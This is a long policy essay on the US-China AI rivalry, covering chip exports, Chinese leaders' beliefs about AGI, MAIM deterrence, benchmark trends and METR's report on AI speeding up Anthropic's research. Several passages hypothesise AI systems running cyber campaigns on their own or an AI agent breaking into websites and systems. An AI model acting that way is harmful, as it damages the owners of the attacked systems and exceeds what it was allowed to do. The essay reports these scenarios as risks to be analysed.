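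Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks their sense of threat depends less on test scores than on other Chinese advantages, many of which people misunderstand. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for China's lack of advanced chips. She responds similarly to claims about talent and data. If she is right, a larger lead would do little to calm the people who are most worried, because their worry comes mainly from these other advantages.

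### Selling chips to China

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December it approved the more powerful H200. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the conditions in the January 2026 rule that followed included independent testing, checks on the buyers, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on shipments to China of half the quantity shipped to American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

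On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, again made the commercial case to lawmakers for selling chips to China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports his view that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from the sales. Opponents include Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS, who wrote that the sales threatened a key advantage of American AI over China's, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026).

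The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough conversion of chips into months. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. If H200 sales doubled the computing power of Chinese companies and nothing else changed, they would take about three months off the American lead. An official who expects AGI by 2028 and thinks a lead compounds might oppose the sales however much revenue they brought in. A colleague who expects a long commercial contest would see a modest setback for American companies, to be weighed against Nvidia's revenue from licensed chips of this generation, which was $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

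Beijing then upset both sides' calculations. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that only a "very small quantity" had arrived when Kessler testified to Congress in July. Beijing was holding the chips back to encourage its companies to buy Chinese ones. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong when Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

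This weakens Huang's argument more than his opponents', because China cannot become dependent on chips that its government keeps out. The believer's estimate of three months was also too high, at least for the mainland, although a Chinese company can train a model on chips located elsewhere. Some of the danger has nothing to do with AGI. Reuters reported, for example, that a Chinese university with close links to the army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist.

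In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule on remote access to chips abroad, which it justified as closing a way around existing restrictions. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, though it calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips provide. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. Tom's Hardware connects it to a scandal over Huang's relationship with a businesswoman whose former company was under investigation for possible chip smuggling, which the company denies. The rule's timing is therefore poor evidence that officials had changed their minds about AGI.

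Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that rented computing abroad supplies about a fifth of the AI computing power that Chinese technology companies use, and could supply a third next year. If computing power doubles every three months, losing a fifth would delay them by about one month and losing a third by about two. Some companies would suffer far more than this average. Moonshot relies heavily on overseas data centres and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses them entirely. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then not appear until the middle of 2027.

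Huang says that a ban on chip sales to China helps Chinese chipmakers by removing American competition, while Amodei wrote in January that selling to China would boost its chip industry. Beijing's import restrictions support Huang's view, since a government that wants to protect its chipmakers from H200s presumably thinks that H200s would hurt them. This disagreement matters most to people who, like Jeffrey Ding, think AI may take ten years or more to change national power.

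### Danger instead of distance

Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department before joining CNAS, thinks the argument over how many months Chinese models trail American ones is a distraction. In *Red Lines* (2026), he proposes judging Chinese models by what they can do. A Chinese model that could run a cyber campaign by itself would threaten the United States whether or not an American model was better. He argues that policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

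His assessment, published in June 2026, covers seven Chinese developers and three kinds of risk, namely military and cyber, information control, and economic. For each he asks what the Chinese state could do with the models and what might follow from their global spread. The leading Chinese systems solved about 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. He considers such scores good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning but not for wider military use. On CyBench, a hacking test, models such as Kimi K2 Thinking could handle simple tasks but needed human guidance for multi-step attacks. He expected Chinese systems to carry out such attacks on their own in 2026. He reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5.

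Most of his recommendations are for the government to gather more information. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release. It has produced three so far, all weeks or months late. The Energy Department would run classified tests, and the State Department would hold monthly meetings with allies. A minister who thinks AGI is impossible could accept all of this. The harm that matters here is one that today's models could cause, so the belief about whether AGI is feasible has very little effect in the formula.

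Relative position still matters, however. If American models find the weaknesses in a power company's software six months before Chinese models can, the company has six months to repair them. That lead is useful even to someone with no view on AGI, but only if defenders get access to the American models in time. Remler himself uses American systems as reference points, because independent tests of Chinese ones are scarce, and one of his charts is titled "A Widening Cyber Gap".

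Remler's estimate also rests on a prior belief about the Chinese Communist Party. He writes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party's requests, and that the most serious risks come from the political system behind the models. Graylin thinks Chinese companies compete with one another far more than they conspire against the United States, although he accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks important national interests are at stake. Remler and Graylin could agree on every test result and on the date of AGI and still disagree about how dangerous a popular Chinese model is.

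Remler goes beyond testing and says that the most effective policies reduce China's overall capacity to develop and use AI. This is a much more demanding aim than watching for particular abilities, and he supports it by arguing that every improvement in Chinese AI adds to all the risks at once. Over a year or two, an adviser can check that argument against the next few models. Over ten years, she would have to predict how much the models will improve, and her estimate would again depend on her belief about AGI.

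## What Chinese leaders are thought to believe about AGI

An adviser estimating the AI threat from China has to judge what Chinese leaders believe about AGI as well as what she believes herself. A government that thinks AGI is decades away has little reason to spend heavily on building it first, and it may not fear an American programme either.

In the worked example, the danger had four steps, and the rival had a 0.6 chance of reaching AGI first. Suppose the adviser who expects AGI soon decides that 0.6 is right only if Beijing also expects it soon and races to build it. Otherwise she puts the chance at 0.2, since Chinese companies might get there by themselves or steal the result. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that Beijing expects AGI soon, the rival's overall chance is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.3. This halves P(D given E, F) from 0.30 to 0.15. Her estimate after the rival's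 release falls from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent, just under the level at which the minister acts, though the adviser's view of the technology hasn't changed.

### Is China racing?

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written in early 2025, presents an argument between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it. They disagree about China's intentions, unlike the two advisers, who disagree about AGI itself. ChinaTalk counts people as convinced of AGI only if they expect AI to surpass humans in essentially all relevant cognitive domains within years, not decades.

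The Believer's strongest evidence comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, which later made Kimi K3, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's ultimate goal. Alibaba also promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending from 2015 to 2024.

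Executives have reasons to make such claims whether or not they believe them. Liang had fewer than most, because DeepSeek's parent company funded all its work and he had no outside investors to impress. Wu's statement is less revealing. He described AGI as able to perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities, and argued that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global output. He could believe this without thinking that AGI would decide the contest between China and the United States. Some of his peers disagreed even about the technology. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

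The evidence about the government is harder to interpret, partly because of translation. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. A couple of months later an article in the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, used the second meaning and said the technology was in its early stages. The Skeptic points out that party media often clarify big announcements in this way, so the article is good evidence of what the leadership meant in 2023. The Believer replies with a February 2025 article in the same newspaper by Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. Gao wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI and called the technology a "strategic commanding height"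 in competition between great powers. His article shows that such ideas had reached people close to the leadership, but not that the leadership had accepted them.

Within weeks of DeepSeek's success, Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Skeptic notes that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's plans for the year then promised wider use of large models, AI-equipped phones and computers, and an expansion of the AI Plus initiative for industry. The meetings are therefore better evidence that Beijing wanted to encourage private companies than that it shared Liang's goal.

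Chinese AI budgets look small beside American ones. The industry ministry listed AGI in a funding round, but alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described aimed at data centres with 1,024 AI processors, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, for AI, robotics, new materials and manufacturing with living cells. OpenAI and its partners intended to spend $100 billion a year on their Stargate data centres.

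The two characters disagree about why China had no giant clusters. The Believer says that American export controls left it without enough chips. The Skeptic says that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them over many small sites that often stood idle. If the Skeptic is right, the obstacle was a lack of conviction. That is a reasonable inference about 2024, although the government might also have found it hard to make provinces and rival companies pool chips they had already bought.

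ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic has the better case, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. Later in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China, writing that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also think it is unclear whether China's top leaders want AGI as the term is usually defined.

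Both articles rely mainly on public plans, speeches and spending, which a government could use to mislead. A very large project would still show up in chip and electricity use, but its purpose would be easier to hide. The third round of China's state semiconductor fund, worth $47 billion, could equally serve an AGI programme, the army or the car industry.

### Newer evidence

Some of the Skeptic's arguments now look dated. He doubted that investors would fund Chinese AGI research, but by January 2026 Zhipu had gone public in Hong Kong, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). That month its founder, Tang Jie, met technical leaders from Tencent and Alibaba at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit. Chinese laboratories evidently still want to be associated with AGI, though using the term proves little. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes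 an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that is jokingly billed as "all about bubbles". She advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to first define "AGI" and specify who they mean by "China".

Beijing's decision to hold back Nvidia's H200 chips in favour of domestic ones is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs about AGI than any speech, because it meant accepting weaker chips. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" and that China's own chip industry was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that expected AGI by 2028 would have wanted every good chip at once, and could have helped its chipmakers later. Beijing's choice makes more sense for a government that expects a competition lasting ten or twenty years.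 The evidence isn't conclusive, since companies could still use some H200s outside the mainland.

The evidence bears on timing, not on whether Chinese leaders think AGI is possible. They could expect it in 2040 and consider domestic chips the best preparation, or they could leave the race to Moonshot and DeepSeek and back the winner when the technology looks ready. This is somewhat reassuring for a two-year threat estimate, but a ten-year estimate has to allow for the leadership changing its mind.

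Views on AGI can change quickly. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, had dismissed people who believed in AGI as delusional. A year later, in February 2025, he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it.

### Deterrence that needs a frightened rival

What Chinese leaders believe matters even more to the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres and power supply. Knowing this, no state could safely race ahead. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it is already the default and that governments should try to make it more stable.

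Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three premises. He works at a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but first published the article in his own newsletter. For simplicity he assumes that the United States is ahead and China does the threatening. He gives each premise a probability, assuming that the ones before it hold:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
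- China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, his estimate of the probability that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by six months or more.

The first premise requires Beijing to believe that superintelligence is coming, that it would be decisive, and that there is still time to act. Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely, and thinks American laboratories are too insecure to prevent it. But spies can only report what a laboratory is doing, not how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power, because nobody in the laboratory knows that either. Delaney adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large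 language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China may be working on other designs when an American laboratory succeeds, and realize this too late to act.

The pace of progress also has to fall within a fairly narrow range. Beijing would have no time to respond if AI improved itself in days, and the United States might never have a decisive lead if it took decades. Delaney thinks progress over months to years would give China time to notice and act.

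His 70 per cent estimate assumes that Chinese awareness will grow a great deal in the next few years. Someone who relies on what Beijing has done so far might start at 30 per cent, which would cut the final figure from 25 to about 11 per cent if the other premises stayed the same. Even a Chinese leader who expected superintelligence might not be afraid of it. He could trust his nuclear weapons to protect him, for the reasons Fearon gives, or expect to copy the American system soon after it appeared.

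Hendrycks and Khoja have jointly answered other objections from critics. Delaney combines their reply with other writing and his own ideas, without marking which answers come from whom. One objection is that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear attack is a definite event, but a country can add computing power gradually and never give its rival an obvious moment to strike. The answer is that uncertainty can deter too. NATO has never specified what a Russian aircraft must do before an ally shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also begin with small cyberattacks, which would show Washington where China's limits were.

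Another objection is that the United States could move its AI underground or spread the work over many sites. Defenders of MAIM reply that computing power is now concentrated and easy to damage, and that protecting it would take time that China could use to catch up. Critics also call missile strikes on civilian data centres unthinkable, and defenders answer that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

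These are decent answers about how a frightened Beijing might behave, but they don't show that Beijing is frightened or soon will be. Delaney takes this gap into account in his policy advice. For those who prefer MAIM to an American race, his suggestions include making China more aware of the risks of racing and keeping laboratory security below the highest level, so that rivals can see what is happening inside. Aschenbrenner wanted the opposite on security. For those who prefer an American race, Delaney recommends trying to convince Beijing that the United States doesn't intend to crush it. Both sides therefore have a stake in what Chinese leaders believe and a reason to find out.

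### Mirror-imaging

Analysts who don't know what a rival thinks often assume it shares their own beliefs, a habit known as mirror-imaging. An American who expects AGI by 2028 can easily imagine Xi ordering the programme she would order in his place. She may then read "general-purpose AI" as AGI, and a fund for chip factories as the first stage of a race. An analyst who doubts AGI may instead assume that Beijing, like him, sees AI only as a market for cheap software, and could fail to notice if a Chinese leader came to expect AGI.

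People who accept that Beijing is not yet racing to build AGI can still project their own views onto Chinese leaders. Aschenbrenner wrote that China would make an all-out effort once it woke up to AGI. He assumed that a Chinese leader who took AGI seriously would reach the same conclusion he did. Such a leader might instead worry about losing control of the technology, or prefer to follow other countries and copy their work.

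Chinese analysts have to guess at American beliefs too, as Soviet analysts did with the Strategic Defense Initiative. Since September 2026, the U.S. government has called all AI "super intelligence". A Chinese analyst who took the term literally might conclude that the Pentagon's renamed AI office is meant to build ASI.

An American crash programme to build AGI could lead China's leaders to believe that AGI is near, the very belief the programme was meant to guard against. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance of AGI within ten years, and Washington announces a Manhattan Project for it. They might reason that the Americans, who have the best laboratories, must know something. If they judge the announcement to be four times as likely if AGI is within reach as it would be otherwise, their estimate rises to about 17%. They would also learn from the announcement that Washington wanted to get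 there first and keep others out, which might alarm them even if they thought success unlikely. They might then start a programme of their own.

American analysts could then point to a real Chinese programme. If they took it as independent confirmation that AGI was near, they would be counting their own government's belief twice, since the Chinese programme would exist largely because of the American one.

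It is uncertain whether a US government AGI programme would lead China to start its own. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and talked openly about AGI for years, and Beijing has not visibly responded with a central project. Chinese leaders may regard the talk as salesmanship. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would "not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition", although ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as diplomacy. A government programme would probably be stronger evidence than company spending, because it would put public money and classified information behind the claim that AGI is near. Congress never funded the programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024, so nobody has seen how Beijing would react.

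### The dialogue with two names

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The White House said that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry did not confirm Trump's account and said only that it respected the American wording (NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*). Two days later, a ministry spokesman still referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said he wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important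 pathway' for global governance*).

This is weak evidence about views on AGI. Trump uses the new term for existing AI, and Beijing could prefer the old one whatever it expects from the technology.

The planned US-China AI incident channel is meant for present dangers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. He thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*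 (2026).

The talks could bear more directly on beliefs. Bessent said on 10 November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks of advanced AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful, saying that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

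Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent emphasised one result of the meeting, an unwritten understanding that people must take part in major military decisions. Neither Reuters' report of his interview nor Bloomberg's, which Mint ran as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, mentions a session of the dialogue. Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Bloomberg adds that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. VOA reported that Trump had also said in Shenzhen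 that week that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Xi's words on human control could suggest that he takes very powerful AI seriously. ChinaTalk's Believer makes a similar argument about Chinese thinkers who worry that AGI could threaten human survival, since people don't fear a technology they think is impossible. But a general can lose control of a badly designed drone today, so a leader who had never thought about AGI might have said the same things as Xi. Chinese negotiators' requests would be better evidence. An American adviser would have good reason to raise her estimate of how seriously Beijing takes AGI if they asked for limits on AI that improves itself, but almost no reason if they asked for warnings about hacked hospitals. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen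 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

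## Whether new evidence brings the two sides together

The AI results of 2025 and 2026 have not settled much between believers and doubters in near-term AGI, because they disagree about more than how capable AI models are. Some former doubters have partly changed their minds, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But other forecasters pushed back their predicted dates for AGI during much of the same period, and people still interpret the newest evidence in opposite ways, often because they disagree about what a high test score means.

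### Progress on tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can handle by the time a human expert would need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon, defined in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task it should complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts OpenAI's later model o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

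Scores on two other tests rose even faster. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them at the launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The best score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

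Anyone who expected models to stall at short programming jobs or school mathematics should have given up that belief by now. The results are less informative about AGI as it is usually defined, because all three tests use self-contained tasks with answers that a computer can check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* cautions that the real-world meaning of such scores is unclear.

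### What the sceptics cite

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the test results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the "AI 2027" scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam thinks tests favour neat tasks because somebody has to mark them right or wrong, whereas real work is messy. He used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not published anything as detailed.

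In September, Naam had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come to a milder conclusion and show their arithmetic. They ask when AI would keep speeding up its own development without any growth in staff or computing power. It happens when a product of three numbers is greater than 1:

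return to research × research gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the first number at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

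Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That averages about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower. They also think the gain per point has been rising and could soon pass 15 per cent.

Their model allows for AI that gets rapidly better at improving algorithms and passing tests but not at most of the work in an economy. So far the effects on business are small. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and the average expected productivity gain over the next three was 1.4 per cent. This is fairly good evidence for Jeffrey Ding's argument that AI takes time to turn into national power.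 It is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because slow adoption would keep the economic effects small whether the models were very strong or mediocre.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The strongest new evidence for those who believe AGI is near is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside the company, examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered any figure from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

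Until then, sceptics could point out that Anthropic's published estimates were less than a doubling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites at least 1.5 times from the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's best estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, with the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

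METR's own caveats give sceptics reasons to doubt its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. The website Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when METR counts every developer's models. However, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is triple the earlier fourfold figure, and the increase would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the models had gained fewer than about eight index points in the meantime. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little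 effort into their answers and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but thinks publication would give others a "roadmap". That worry is reasonable for a company with Chinese competitors close behind, but withholding the evidence prolongs the dispute. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic told readers that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is very alarmed by the findings, also wants far more concrete evidence to be public.

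An adviser can accept the report without raising her estimate of the threat from China. Suppose she starts with the believer's prior of 0.6 that AGI is reachable, and the report raises it to 0.75. She also decides that an American company that speeds up its own research will be harder to overtake, so she cuts the chance that the rival gets to AGI first from 0.6 to 0.4. Her estimate then falls from 18.4 per cent to about 15, even though she is more confident that AGI is reachable. If she thinks Chinese spies could steal Anthropic's methods, she might leave that chance at 0.6, and her estimate would rise to about 23 per cent.

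### Forecasts that moved apart

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has asked since 2020 when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system. In a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) from the end of August 2025, the median answer was April 2027. Two months later it was October 2027, and by late July 2026 it was August 2028. The median had moved 16 months later in 11 months, so forecasters expected a longer wait than they had a year earlier. The wording may be partly responsible, since a capable system would not count if nobody put it through the required tests. The July figure also does not reflect METR's report, which came out three months later.

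The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027" in 2025, has revised its forecasts in both directions. The scenario had AI go from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, which at first was close to what its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted a story detailed enough to be wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75. At 65 per cent, the jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

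By then Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts later, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again. His median date for an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than the AI went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had also stopped relying only on METR's time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation, and now preferred to measure how much AI speeds up engineers.

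The largest change followed METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone on their team expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They mean an AI good enough that a company would be better off with it and no human researchers than with the best human team and no AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The team calculates that AI's contribution to the pace of research is now five months ahead of their scenario.

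That calculation compares one quantity at one company, and the team relied on METR's report more than on any other source. Progress could therefore be ahead of the scenario on research speed and still behind it on the measures the team graded in February. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting (*Quickly, There's No Time*).

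The gap between groups is still wide. The median date for AGI was 2032 among practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues and 2050 among the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which used a demanding definition.

### How one result can move two people apart

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that two people with opposing views can see the same evidence and both become more convinced, without either of them reasoning badly. If the evidence bears directly on the claim and both people agree how strongly, their beliefs must move in the same direction. But if the meaning of the evidence depends on something else that they disagree about, their beliefs can correctly move in opposite directions.

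For AI, the something else is what tests measure. In this example, with invented numbers, a laboratory announces a record score. Both advisers accept the following probabilities of seeing such a record:

| | AGI reachable in the period | AGI not reachable in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tests track general ability | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Tests track practice on similar tasks | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the top row, a record is three times as likely if AGI is reachable as if it is not. In the bottom row, a record is slightly more likely if AGI is not reachable, on the theory that laboratories train their models hardest for tests when more general methods work less well than they had hoped.

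The believer is 80 per cent confident that tests track general ability. For her, the probability of the record is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 if AGI is reachable and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26 if it is not. This likelihood ratio of about 2.2 raises her belief that AGI is reachable from 60 to 76 per cent. The doubter is only 10 per cent confident that tests track general ability. For him, the two probabilities are 0.42 and 0.47, and the ratio of about 0.9 lowers his belief from 5 to 4.5 per cent.

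His estimate would fall even if it had started higher. Someone who began at 60 per cent but shared his view of tests would drop to about 57. The record also lowers his confidence that tests track general ability from 10 per cent to about 5, so the next record will impress him even less. If both of them put that probability at 50 per cent, the ratio would be about 1.4 for each, and both would become more confident that AGI is near.

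Informed people disagree about this. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, laboratories commonly employ people to create training data that closely resembles the popular tests. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, doubts that even fully automated AI research would bring ability in every field, because a model needs suitable data to practise on. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research is rather like mathematics, where models went very quickly from failing at sums to solving famous problems.

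ARC-AGI-3 helps somewhat to bring the two sides together because its puzzles are designed to be unfamiliar. People who doubt that AGI is near should find a record score on it harder to dismiss than one on a well-known programming test. Data from real work, of the kind Naam wants, would help more.

### Changing one's mind and moving the goalposts

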